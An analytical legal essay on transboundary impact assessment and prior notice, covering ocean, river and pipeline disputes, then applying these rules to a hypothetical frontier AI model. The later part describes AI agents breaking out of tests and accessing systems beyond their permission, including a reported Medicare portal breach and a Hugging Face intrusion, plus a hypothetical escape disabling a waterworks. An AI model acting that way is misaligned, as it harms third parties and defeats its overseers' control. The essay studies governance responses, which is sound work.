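A negotiating text published by the United Nations listed "minor or transitory" and "substantial pollution" as alternative tests for activities in a state's own waters that affect the high seas. The final agreement uses the lower test to trigger screening and the higher one to trigger a full assessment. For activities in national waters, it kept only the higher test, and it lets the state use its own assessment procedure if the state publishes the results. This rule could cover A's oil fields but not a coal power station on land. Article 206 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea may cover both.

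The screening stage improves on the self-screening in the river cases, because if A decides against a full assessment of the farm, it must open that decision to scrutiny by other governments and scientists. But A still decides privately whether to screen the farm at all, and it does not have to if it thinks the farm's effects will be minor and are well understood. The agreement also exempts warships, and Part IV does not apply to other government ships on non-commercial service.

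The agreement also gives priority to the states likely to be most affected. A must give all states a chance to take part, particularly nearby coastal states such as B and states that already fish or work in the area. This is more practical than treating more than 190 governments as equally affected by one fish farm.

### Why the final decision stayed national

A decides whether the fish farm goes ahead, and nobody else has to agree. It may authorise the farm only if it has determined that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant adverse impacts. In March 2022 the negotiators accepted a tiered approach to assessment but could not agree on who would make the final decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 March*, 2026).

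States probably left the decision to national governments because the Convention on the Law of the Sea already makes each state responsible for activities under its jurisdiction, and because a government is unlikely to want a conference of 100 others to vote on its companies' permits. Such a vote could take years and be decided by unrelated disputes. Strong international control might also have kept some states out of the agreement, which then could not have regulated their ships.

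However, the usual argument against a veto is weaker on the high seas, because A would be using a freedom that every other state shares rather than building on its own territory, as France did at Lake Lanoux. States have also accepted that the International Seabed Authority must approve plans to explore or mine the deep seabed. A would therefore give up much less by accepting a neutral decision on the most dangerous high seas projects than by accepting one on its chlorine plant. The process would still need a safeguard against delay, such as a rule that A may proceed if the international body does not decide in time.

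The duty to carry out strategic assessments is also weak. Each party need only "consider" assessing its plans and programmes for the high seas, whereas the Kiev Protocol makes such assessments compulsory for many plans on land. The conference of the parties may itself assess a whole area or region, which could be more valuable. If six countries each license fish farms in the same waters, the conference could estimate the farms' combined effect, and each country would then have to take the results into account in its own assessments.

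### The first conference

The first conference of the parties is due to meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the conference will establish the secretariat, settle the subsidiary bodies' terms of reference and decide how to activate the funds. The institute warns that early procedural decisions often have lasting effects, and urges African delegations to prepare together.

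Preparatory talks ended in April 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that governments agreed on a process for starting the clearing house, the agreement's public information system, but not on the conference's rules of procedure, the subsidiary bodies' terms of reference or the financial rules. It also reports that Belgium, Chile and China are competing to host the secretariat. The subsidiary bodies include the scientific body, whose experts are supposed to check draft assessments. Parties already have duties to assess their projects, but these experts have not yet started work.

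Governments also disagreed about outside observers. Many wanted to admit scientists, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples only if no party objected. Others pointed out that a single government could then exclude a critic, even though the agreement forbids unduly restrictive rules on participation.

### Who should receive the notice

A clearing house is the easiest way to notify every state at once. The state planning the activity posts its draft assessment there, and the comment period can run from the date of posting. But posting a document does not ensure that anyone reads it. The Aarhus committee made a similar point about the Temelín plant. A small island government with a handful of environmental officials can hardly study every notice. The system should at least send alerts, sorted by region and type of activity, with a summary in languages the recipients use.

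A scientific body can do some of the reading for states that lack experts. It can also compare notices from different countries, so it may be the first to see that twenty small projects together have the effect of a large one. But it depends on the information states send it, and under the BBNJ Agreement it can only comment and recommend. Governments will also take its criticism less seriously if they think its members speak for their own countries.

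An international organisation can set deadlines and hold one round of talks instead of 190. It is also better suited than scientists to questions of fairness, such as whether a state should give up oil income to protect an island. However, a state that does not join the organisation might not send notices or answer questions.

The most workable arrangement would combine them. A would publish its plan for the twenty oil fields before deciding on it, and the scientific body would check the emissions estimate and identify the states most at risk. The organisation would then hold a single consultation with a fixed end date, open to all states but with time reserved for those most at risk. A could still issue the licences, but only after publishing a reply to the main objections. The BBNJ Agreement already provides for most of this on the high seas, but not for a single collective consultation.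 For the atmosphere, the UN climate secretariat could publish the notices, but governments would have to assign a scientific body to review individual plans.

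## Whether consultation changes projects

Most of the disputes described so far ended with the project in place, even where a court or committee found that the state of origin had broken the rules. The duties to notify and consult are worth much more if they regularly change what gets built. States have notified and consulted each other for decades, but there is little evidence that doing so changes projects.

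### What counts as a change

A success rate for consultation is not very informative if it counts all resulting changes equally. After consulting B about the chlorine plant, A could abandon it, move it inland, fit smaller tanks, add an alarm line to B's fire service, start a year later or pay for shelters in the town. It could also build the plant as planned and send B better maps of where the gas would go. Moving the plant or fitting smaller tanks would greatly reduce the danger to B. The maps would not change the plant but might help B evacuate people in time. Compensation would help victims without making the plant safer, and a delay would be useful only if somebody used the time.

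The evidence can understate the effect of consultation. If State A's engineers know that State B's engineers will read their study, they may choose smaller tanks before sending it. The first plan B sees then already includes the improvement, so B has nothing to object to and no dispute follows. Court cases are mostly about projects where this did not happen.

Nobody can observe what A would have built without consulting B, so the effect of consultation can't be measured directly. The practical substitute is to compare the first notified plan with the finished plant and ask who wanted each change. This comparison misses quiet improvements. It can also make consultation look more effective than it is, by counting changes that would have happened anyway. A's insurer might have demanded smaller tanks regardless, or A might have announced huge tanks so that it could later give them up as a concession.

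### The Espoo reviews

States have applied the Espoo Convention and its Protocol in more than 1,000 cross-border cases, according to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff. The magazine says early dialogue can lead to better outcomes but gives no figures for them.

The convention's periodic reviews summarise governments' answers to a questionnaire, so they do not supply the figures either. The sixth review, the United Nations' *Осуществление конвенции об оценке воздействия на окружающую среду в трансграничном контексте* (2021), covers 2016 to 2018. In an earlier round, UNECE (2008) asked governments to list their cross-border procedures and, if possible, explain why they had applied the convention. Canada and Cyprus were among those with no experience to report for the period.

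Such answers help show how often states use the procedure and where it causes practical trouble. They do not establish whether consultation changed a project, such as the route of a motorway, and they come from the governments that ran the procedure. A better study would take perhaps 100 of the 1,000 cases at random and compare each notified plan with what the developer built, but nobody seems to have done this.

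### Notices under the World Bank's policy

The World Bank adopted its first policy on projects on shared waters in 1956, and later made notifying the other states on the river a general condition of its loans. Salman's *The World Bank Policy for Projects on International Waterways*, a 2009 study by one of the bank's lawyers, reports that many states never replied, very few objected, and the bank never upheld an objection. The study does not give the total number of notices.

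This does not prove that notice is a formality, because the bank screens projects first. It will not finance a project that would cause appreciable harm to another state unless the states reach an agreement, so the most harmful proposals should be dropped or changed before anyone sends a notice. Some projects also gained safeguards. When Ethiopia planned small irrigation schemes, other states on its rivers asked exactly how much water the schemes would take. The bank could provide only maximum estimates, so the credit agreement required payments for the schemes on any river to stop once withdrawals reached the notified limit. In another case, a state accepted a project on a shared aquifer on condition that neither country drilled wells within a certain distance of the border.

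The policy has also changed projects in ways that helped nobody. When a borrower refused to let anyone notify its neighbours, the bank dropped the project or removed the parts on shared rivers. Repairs to existing works are exempt, and Salman found that borrowers or the bank sometimes limited a project to repairs to avoid giving notice. These countries gave up irrigation or power to avoid notifying neighbours who could not have vetoed the works.

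The bank has appointed independent experts to examine an objection only once. Somalia wanted to build a 75-metre dam at Baardhere on the Juba river, and in 1987 Ethiopia, which lies upstream, objected that the dam would restrict its own future use of the water. The experts agreed with the bank in 1989 that the dam would not cause Ethiopia appreciable harm, although they had not visited the country. Somalia's security then collapsed and the project ended, so the case should not be counted as one in which a neighbour's objection stopped a dam.

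### How often assessments alter decisions at home

The evidence on domestic impact assessments is better. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 US federal assessments over 22 years and found that public comments substantively altered the decision in 62 per cent of them. Agencies changed the alternatives under study in 78 cases and credited the public in 69 of those. They changed the measures for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited the public in all of them. They chose a completely new preferred option much less often, though the study's summary gives two inconsistent figures for this, 11 per cent and 21 out of 104.

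These figures rely on the agencies' own explanations. Agencies have some reason to overstate the public's influence, because a decision that responds to the public is easier to defend.

Older results are less encouraging. Cashmore's *Evaluating the effectiveness of EIA* cites a 1993 study by Kobus and Lee in which the assessment was "important" to 55 per cent of permit decisions and "very important" to none. Assessments led to minor design changes in 47 per cent of cases and major ones in 11 per cent. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that assessments play a limited role in permit decisions and project design, mainly because authorities make only passive use of them. Cashmore and his colleagues suspected that assessments had larger, slower effects on how officials and companies work, but had little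 data on this.

So even within one country, projects often change in small ways but rarely in large ones. The effect is probably even weaker across a border. US residents can ask a federal court to halt a project if the agency has not followed the assessment procedure, and they can vote against the politicians who approved it, but people abroad usually can't do either.

### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

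Ethiopia began building its dam on the Blue Nile in April 2011 without first consulting Sudan and Egypt, although Egypt gets nearly all its water from the Nile. The reservoir holds about 74 billion cubic metres, roughly one and a half times what the Blue Nile carries in an average year. The main danger to Egypt was therefore that Ethiopia would fill the reservoir too fast or hold back water during a long drought.

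Ethiopia, Egypt and Sudan began talks on the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam after construction had started. A panel with experts from the three countries and four from elsewhere reported in May 2013 that Ethiopia's studies of the downstream effects were inadequate. Ethiopia had diverted the river for construction a few days earlier. In March 2015 the three governments signed a declaration of principles, promising to cooperate on filling and operating the dam. Later talks, including rounds in Washington and under the African Union, failed to produce detailed rules. Egypt wanted binding commitments on releases during droughts, while Ethiopia feared that these would limit its future use of the river and amount to a water-sharing treaty. Ethiopia started filling the reservoir in July 2020 and inaugurated the dam on 9 September 2025 without an agreement.

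The talks had some effect on safety. In the 2015 declaration, Egypt and Sudan acknowledged that Ethiopia was carrying out the panel's recommendations on the dam's safety, which matters a great deal to Sudanese towns below it. It is less clear whether the talks slowed the filling. Ethiopia filled the reservoir over several rainy seasons, but the unfinished wall could not have held all the water in the first year anyway.

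Egypt had little leverage over Ethiopia. Ethiopia paid for the dam largely from its own resources, so lenders could not insist on notice. Leb (2023) notes that the World Bank and two newer development banks require notice at a lower threshold than customary law does, but these rules apply only to projects the banks finance.

Consultation over the Xayaburi dam, on the Mekong in Laos, had a somewhat better result. It was run by the Mekong River Commission, a joint body of Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. Laos would not accept calls for a ten-year moratorium on dams across the main river, and the consultation ended without agreement. But according to the East-West Center, the commission's technical review led to a redesign and considerable extra spending to let fish and sediment pass.

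Critics have good reason to discount this success. International Rivers (2013), a campaign group, says that Laos and the developer began work in late 2010, before the four governments met to discuss the dam. The Stimson Center considered the commission ineffective at resolving disputes because its members would not give up control. These criticisms can be consistent with the success, because better fish passages did not threaten the project, which Laos never treated as negotiable.

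### The Bystroe canal

In May 2004 Ukraine began dredging a shipping channel through the Bystroe, a branch of the Danube in the Ukrainian part of the delta. The channel would let ships reach the Black Sea without paying to use Romania's route. The delta is one of Europe's most important wetlands for birds and fish, and much of it lies in Romania. Ukraine had not notified Romania under the Espoo Convention, and ships began using the channel that August.

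Romania asked for an inquiry commission the same month. Under the convention, such a commission should take no more than four months, but this one reported in July 2006. Its members, including the expert Ukraine appointed, agreed that the canal was likely to have significant adverse effects in Romania, for instance on fish. The commission served its purpose, since Ukraine could no longer credibly call the project a domestic matter, but its finding came almost two years after the first ships used the canal.

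In 2008 the parties to the convention found Ukraine in breach and issued a caution, to take effect that October unless Ukraine stopped the works and withdrew its approval. Ukraine assessed the second, deeper phase and discussed it with Romania, which it had not done for the first. But the channel stayed open, and the parties were still dissatisfied at later meetings.

The dispute over the Bystroe Canal resumed in February 2023, nearly twenty years after Romania first complained about it, when Romania learned from a public announcement that Ukraine had deepened the channel to 6.5 metres. Russia's invasion had made Ukraine's Danube ports vital for exporting grain. Ukraine called the work maintenance, but Romania suspected a larger project and sent its own specialists to measure the depth. The distinction matters because the Espoo Convention covers only new activities and major changes to existing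 ones.

### The Nord Stream pipelines

The first Nord Stream project ran two parallel gas pipelines, each about 1,220 kilometres long, along the Baltic seabed from Russia to Germany. They crossed the waters of Russia, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Germany, and could also affect Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The states of origin gave notice in November 2006, about three years before the main permits. Russia took part although it had never ratified the Espoo Convention.

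The plans changed considerably in those three years. The company dropped plans for a service platform off the Swedish island of Gotland. Near the Danish island of Bornholm, it first moved the route north to avoid waters that Denmark and Poland both claimed, then moved it again because the Danish authorities were concerned about the busy shipping lane there. In a German bay, it had to schedule construction around the herring spawning season.

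Consultation was only part of the reason for these changes. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state must consent to the course of a pipeline across its continental shelf. Sweden, Denmark and Finland were therefore negotiating over permits they could refuse or delay. Poland and the Baltic states, which mostly had only a right to comment, got less. Their main objection was that the pipelines would make Europe more dependent on Russia, and an environmental assessment could not settle that.

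Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines along a similar route, makes the role of permits even clearer. In 2017 Denmark passed a law that allowed it to refuse pipelines in its territorial sea on grounds of foreign policy and security. The company eventually gave up its preferred route through those waters, and in October 2019 Denmark approved a route further offshore. The new law probably affected the route more than any comment on the environmental report.

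### The outcomes compared

| Project | When affected states could comment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lac Lanoux | Before and during construction | France agreed to return all the water and accepted joint supervision |
| Fray Bentos mills | After the first permits | One company left its site; the other mill stayed, with joint monitoring |
| San Juan dredging | No prior notice, and none due | Nicaragua promised a study before any substantial expansion |
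| Costa Rica's road | No prior notice | Costa Rica must assess risky further works |
| MOX plant | Mainly after construction | More information for Ireland; no known redesign |
| Ostrovets | After Belarus chose the site | A longer assessment; the same site |
| Hinkley Point C | Four years after approval | No known redesign; Britain gave notice of later plants |
| Polish nuclear programme | Before adoption, but after the choice of nuclear power | The developer had to compare at least two sites |
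| Ethiopian dam | After construction began | Safety improvements; no agreed rules on filling |
| Xayaburi | Before the main works | Better passage for fish and sediment |
| Bystroe canal | After the first phase opened | An assessment and talks for the second phase |
| Nord Stream | Three years before the permits | A different route and no platform off Gotland |

None of these states gave up its project because of a neighbour's objections. Apart from Nord Stream, the only relocation in the table is by ENCE, the Spanish company that left Fray Bentos in 2006. Argentine protesters were blocking bridges into Uruguay at the time, but the company attributed the move to the difficulty of running two large mills so close together. The treaty procedure plays little part in either explanation.

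The table lists well-known disputes rather than a representative sample, so it probably understates how often consultation works. It is more useful for comparing cases. Projects changed most where talks began before permits were issued or where the affected state had some other leverage over the project.

### Knox's scepticism and Craik's reply

Knox (2002), in *The Myth and Reality of Transboundary Environmental Impact Assessment*, argues that states allow pollution to cross their borders all the time and that agreements on assessment do not stop them. The purpose of the agreements, on this view, is to prevent discrimination by giving people abroad the same procedure that a state already gives its own residents. Knox contrasts this account with a "dominant story", regarded in the paper as largely a myth, in which international law forbids cross-border pollution and states therefore agree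 to assess their projects for it.

If Knox is right, B can expect about as much from consultation as A's own residents get. Where a government ignores objections at home, equal treatment does little for its neighbours, and Ostrovets fits this pattern well. Many countries have not provided even equal treatment. In a collection Knox cites, only four of twenty African countries with rules on impact assessment had provisions on effects abroad.

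Neil Craik, a Canadian legal scholar, gives procedure more credit in a 2008 book on the international law of impact assessment. He accepts that an assessment rarely forces a result, but argues that it gives officials facts they would not otherwise have had, makes a government justify its plan in terms that outsiders can challenge, and gives domestic opponents something to use against the plan. Assessment can also change whom a government hires. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of a dam-building agency full of civil engineers. Once the law makes it study fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will argue for them within the agency.

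The evidence favours Knox on whether a project goes ahead, but Craik has the better case on how a state builds it and how that state treats its next project. Laos improved its fish passages without conceding that it needed anyone's approval, and Britain notified Austria about Sizewell C while still denying that it had broken the rules over Hinkley Point C. The American figures on public comments are consistent with this, although they come from a country where courts can enforce the procedure.

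But Craik's mechanisms work only if someone can use the information, whether a court, a lender, a coastal state that can refuse a permit or voters in the state of origin. It also helps if the affected state asks for something that would still let the project go ahead. Spain made no progress while it opposed any diversion of Lake Lanoux, but it later obtained a delivery timetable suited to irrigation. An affected state that believes no version of a project is safe cannot honestly make such a request, and for that state consultation is a poor substitute for a court.

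Timing is the condition that governments could most easily improve. In southern Africa, the Zambezi agreement requires notice of any project that may adversely affect the river or another member state (International Water Law Project, *The principle of prior notification*, 2020). Under the detailed procedures, a state gives preliminary notice once it has decided that a project is feasible, and full notice later. The preliminary notice allows neighbours to help decide what the assessment should cover. If A gave such notice of the chlorine plant, B could argue for the inland site before A had spent anything on the site near the border.

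## Applying the 2001 articles to frontier AI

The International Law Commission wrote its 2001 articles mainly with factories, dams and reactors in mind, but they cover hazardous activities in general. They are therefore a good way to test how far the existing law on prior notice applies to frontier AI. The answer depends largely on whether the harm comes through the activity's "physical consequences", a condition that a chlorine plant easily meets.

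Suppose a US company trains a model called Heron in two data centres, one in Texas and one in Norway. For several months its staff use Heron to write software, and they test how well it can hack. The company then sells access to Heron worldwide over the internet, keeping the weights on servers that it rents in several countries. It also publishes the weights of a second version, Heron Open. A firm in Brazil downloads them, removes the safeguards and sells the altered model.

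### Who is the state of origin

A state can be the state of origin because someone plans or carries out the activity there. The International Law Commission made territory the main test, followed by jurisdiction and control. Part of Heron's training happens in Norway, so Norway cannot dismiss it as an American matter. Where several states qualify, each must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly with the others.

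| Stage | State of origin | States at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The US and Norway | Any state whose computers Heron could reach |
| Use inside the company | The US, and any other state where Heron runs | Any state whose computers Heron could reach |
| Cloud service | The US, and the states that host the servers | States with users, and states that users could attack |
| Published weights | The US | Potentially every state |
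| Altered version | Brazil, with the US still answerable for the original release | Potentially every state |

If the company did all of the training in Norway, it would be harder to decide which states have the duties. The better reading includes the US, because engineers there would still design the model and decide when to start the run, so the US would qualify as the place where the company plans the activity. The US government is also the one most able to question the company. Norway alone might have the duties on another reading, since the Commission wrote that territorial jurisdiction prevails over competing kinds. But Norwegian officials might know little about Heron beyond its electricity use, and a company could then choose its regulator through its choice of data centre.

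When a foreign ship passes through a coastal state's waters, the Commission puts the duties on the ship's flag state. Norway's position is not comparable, because it is free to regulate a data centre on its own land, while international law limits what a coastal state may do to a passing ship.

The Commission used the word "control" for states that govern a place without any legal right to do so, as South Africa once governed Namibia. The word does not refer to a company's technical control over its software, so the US does not become the state of origin merely because an American engineer can switch Heron off.

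Testing by outside organisations can make more than one state a state of origin. OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by other organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. If a model damaged a foreign computer during a British agency's test in Britain, the UK would be a state of origin. The US might be one too if a company there had supplied the model with reduced safeguards.

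The US has already shown that it can intervene at the release stage, so it can hardly claim that it has no jurisdiction over releases. In June 2026, it restricted the release of advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of cybersecurity concerns, according to the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

Under article 6, Brazil should require a permit before a firm makes a change that turns a harmless model into a dangerous one. In practice, Brazil may never learn of the change, because removing safeguards takes far less computing power than training a model. The US cannot leave the problem to Brazil alone, since anyone could foresee that some users would remove the safeguards. The US assessment of Heron Open should therefore cover altered copies as well as the model the company publishes.

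There is little law on who is responsible when an AI model developed in one country causes harm in another. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the firm's own liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran discusses compensation from companies, but a state bringing a claim against the US would face much the same uncertainty.

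Most governments would be affected states at some stage but would not be states of origin at any stage. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, writes that these governments have little insight into how others develop AI systems and little influence over it. The Commission partly anticipated the difficulty of informing so many states. It suggested that where information concerns many states, the state of origin could share it through a competent international organisation instead of contacting each one.

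### The "physical consequences" test

The Commission limited the articles to physical consequences to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. For example, the articles cover the risk that stockpiled explosives will go off by accident, but not harm from a later attack, because storing weapons does not entail using them.

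The articles probably cover what Heron does, and not only the data centre's fuel tanks. A strict reader could object that Heron is a set of numbers and that numbers have no physical quality, but Heron acts only when chips run it, and its outputs reach other machines as electrical signals. The Commission also accepted that a chain of causation can have several intermediate links. If faulty software opened a dam's gates and flooded a town across the border, few people would say that the articles did not apply because the fault was in the software.

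The more difficult question is whether the harm arises from the activity itself or from someone's later decision to misuse it.

**Loss of control.** Suppose that during internal testing Heron gets out of its test environment and shuts down the pumps at a foreign waterworks, leaving a city without safe water. The articles should cover this case, which resembles the accidental explosion because nobody decided to attack the city. The Commission wrote that the risk of most activities depends mainly on how, where and for what purpose people carry them out. It should not matter, then, that Heron, unlike explosives, is dangerous only if it has an internet connection and the waterworks has weak security.

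**Attacks on infrastructure.** If a criminal gang used Heron through the cloud to shut down the same pumps, the case would be closer to the use of a stockpiled weapon. One argument for including it is that an army guards its weapons and decides when to fire them, whereas the company sells access to strangers and its own servers carry out part of the attack. That is a good reason to widen the rule, but it is less convincing as a reading of the existing one, because the attack still depends on a gang choosing to make it.

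**Biological misuse.** Heron might explain to a terrorist group how to make a virus more contagious. The epidemic would be physical, and Heron might have supplied the one step the group could not manage alone. However, the group would still have to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the virus. Heron would contribute information, much as a textbook does, so the articles probably would not apply. They would apply if Heron were running an automated laboratory and let a virus escape by mistake.

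**Economic disruption.** The articles do not cover harm that comes through prices and competition, such as foreign call-centre workers losing their jobs to Heron. Mass unemployment arguably damages people's health, but so do many trade policies, which the Commission meant to leave out. It is less clear whether the articles would apply if an agent accidentally deleted a foreign bank's records, because they cover harm to property but do not specify whether data count as property.

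The city with the waterworks loses its water in either case but can claim notification only of the accident. The limit also affects compensation, because the International Law Commission gave its later principles on allocating loss the same scope as the prevention articles.

In practice the gap may be narrower than it looks. If the US had to notify other states because Heron might escape, the information it sent would include the tests of Heron's hacking ability, which are just as useful for judging what a criminal could do with Heron.

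### Foreseeability

The articles do not make a state responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. An earlier draft by the International Law Commission included a bracketed clause on activities that carried no foreseeable risk but caused harm anyway, and the final text leaves it out.

This could exclude many AI accidents. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and that AI agents may act unpredictably. But a government does not need to predict the exact accident. An engineer who knows that a reservoir wall is weak can foresee a flood without knowing which houses it will reach. Similarly, a government can foresee that an agent with hacking skills, internet access and few safeguards may break into someone's computers.

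OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the intrusion. After this incident, an informed observer could hardly call a similar one unforeseeable.

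The company usually has this evidence before its government does. The Commission's objective test partly addresses this problem, because a government cannot avoid the duty by never asking for the evidence.

### Assessing a risk when experts disagree

Engineers can use the record of similar tanks to estimate how often a chlorine tank will rupture, but no comparable record exists for a model like Heron. Tran describes the probability and severity of AI harms as indeterminate. Experts who have read the same evidence can give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

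This need not affect the duty to notify. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of Heron escaping and killing a million people abroad between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between one and 10,000 deaths a year. The articles covered the chlorine plant, whose expected loss was only 0.06 deaths a year (a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing 3,000 people). Even the lowest estimate for Heron is about 17 times as large, so the US would owe notice whichever expert was right.

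The disagreement matters much more for what happens next. At 1 in 1 million, better monitoring might be enough, but at 1 in 100 the US should not permit Heron. An honest assessment would report the whole range and explain which assumptions produce the high and low figures. Foreign experts could then challenge those assumptions, which is more useful than arguing over an average.

This calculation is open to abuse, because anyone can invent an accident, assign it a million deaths and multiply by a probability. The estimate needs support, such as a plausible account of how the accident would happen and test results showing that Heron can carry out the main steps. A probability above zero is not enough, since almost any accident has one.

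### Six months and the pace of releases

Suppose the company finishes a new version of Heron every three months. If the US sends notice of the first version on 1 March, the six-month wait under article 8 could last until 1 September, when the company will have finished two newer versions. Competitors in countries that do not wait would also gain half a year.

This is a serious objection to applying the rule mechanically, but the wait ends once the affected states reply, and the US could reduce the delay in two other ways. It could send the notice before training, so that the wait overlaps with training, although nobody would yet know exactly what Heron could do. It could also assess a series of similar versions together and give new notice only of major changes. The Commission's examples of such changes include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Letting Heron act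 on the internet without supervision would probably qualify, but better translation into Portuguese would not.

The wait also works only if there is a permit to delay. Article 6 requires one, but the US has no general licensing system for AI models, despite its interventions in June 2026. A permit for public release would not be enough either, because Heron could escape while only the company's staff were using it.

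Details are harder to keep secret when so many governments receive them. A detailed account of how Heron broke into a test network would help defenders in Norway, but it would also help attackers if one of 190 governments leaked it. Under the national security exception in article 14, the US could probably withhold the details, but it would still have to describe the danger in general terms.

### The Medicare breach

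A 2026 incident shows how differently these duties work before and after something goes wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August.

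The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. It sent the email to an inbox for public tips, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

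*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

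Under the 2001 articles, Australia would complain that the US had not warned it without delay of an emergency. But the emergency must concern an activity the articles cover, and the known damage from this breach was probably neither physical nor significant. Australia would have to argue that running such agents carries a risk of far worse physical accidents, and that this breach was a warning of one.

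Corfu Channel offers a simpler argument. The flaw in the portal was still there in September, so other hackers could have used it, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days before it warned anyone in Australia. If the US government had known too, it would have been in much the same position as Albania with its minefield. But OpenAI's security team, unlike Albania's lookouts, does not work for the state. Australia would have to show that the US government knew of the flaw or failed to take reasonable steps to find out about such incidents.

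The second claim has some support. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such incidents. Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that OpenAI was drafting a voluntary reporting framework and acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment. A government that does not require companies to report these incidents will often have no information about them to pass on.

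Prior notice would have had to be general, because nobody could have told Australia in May that an agent would attack this particular portal. The US could have told other governments that its companies were running agents with internet access and reduced safeguards, and explained what limits applied. Australia might then have asked the company to keep such agents away from government systems, which would have taken very little effort. The two governments could also have named emergency contacts, as the Commission recommends. A contact who answered at night would have saved most of the nine days that Canberra lost, but would not have shortened the 83 days that OpenAI took.

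### Does remote access resemble an import?

An affected state would have a much stronger position if access to Heron counted as an import, because the treaties on waste, chemicals and modified organisms let states refuse imports. None of these treaties covers AI models, but comparing them helps show what a right of refusal could achieve.

The cloud service resembles an import in an important way: if Kenya refuses to let the company serve customers there, the company can still run Heron in the US and sell it elsewhere. Kenya would control what its own residents use without controlling what Americans build, which is the best justification for import consent. A refusal could work well against harm to users. Oweke describes cancer detection systems that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because their developers trained them on data from rich countries. Kenya could keep such a system out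 of its hospitals until somebody had tested it on Kenyan patients.

But a refusal would not protect Kenya from a gang abroad that used Heron to attack its power grid, or from Heron itself if it escaped. For these dangers Heron is more like the chlorine plant, and Kenya would need the US to take precautions. Kenya would find published weights even harder to refuse, because anyone there could download Heron Open in secret and the government could not send it back as it could a container of sludge.

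### Other legal bases

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden base a duty to regulate AI on law outside the 2001 articles. They argue that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, because precaution is a general principle of international law and because human rights treaties require states to protect life. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is, but argue that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction when the harm would be irreversible.

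This approach avoids the "physical consequences" test, so it could cover an engineered virus as well as an escape. It also has a basis in treaties that bind many states, including the US. But precaution is a weak foundation because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate its exact content, and because the International Court of Justice held in the pulp mills case that it did not shift the burden of proof.

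States disagree about whether the duty to protect life covers people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must also guard against foreseeable threats to life abroad from companies based in their territory, but the US has long denied that the main human rights treaty it has joined applies outside its borders. This disagreement matters a great deal for a disaster that affected only Kenya, but hardly at all for extinction, which would kill Americans too.

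Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly produces a duty to regulate, which the US could meet by imposing strict rules on Heron without notifying other states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights connected the right to life with notice to other states in its 2017 opinion on the environment. That connection is probably the best way to close this gap, but the US has not joined the treaty the court was interpreting.

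The duty of due diligence in cyberspace fits deliberate attacks better than the 2001 articles do. If the US learns that a gang is using Heron on American servers against a foreign waterworks, it should take reasonable steps to stop the gang, whether or not the articles apply. Just Security's article extends this to a duty of care over the agents that a state allows companies to develop and deploy, though it says only that international law "arguably" imposes one. France, the Netherlands and Japan have treated due diligence in cyberspace as binding, while Britain and New Zealand have doubted that customary law has developed that far. The rule also depends largely on what a state already knows, so it is more likely to lead to warnings than to assessments.

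A few newer laws deal with AI directly. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires members to manage risks to human rights and to exchange relevant information as appropriate. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of the largest general-purpose models and to assess their systemic risks. The EU gets this information directly from developers as a condition of access to its market, but the Act does not require the US government to share any information.

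### The sceptical case

A sceptic can argue that no state now owes another prior notice of an AI model. The 2001 articles are not binding, and no government is known to have notified its neighbours of a training run because it believed custom required it. The court decisions on assessment and notice concern rivers, the sea and the climate, and in the Silala case the judges would not widen the duty without evidence of general practice.

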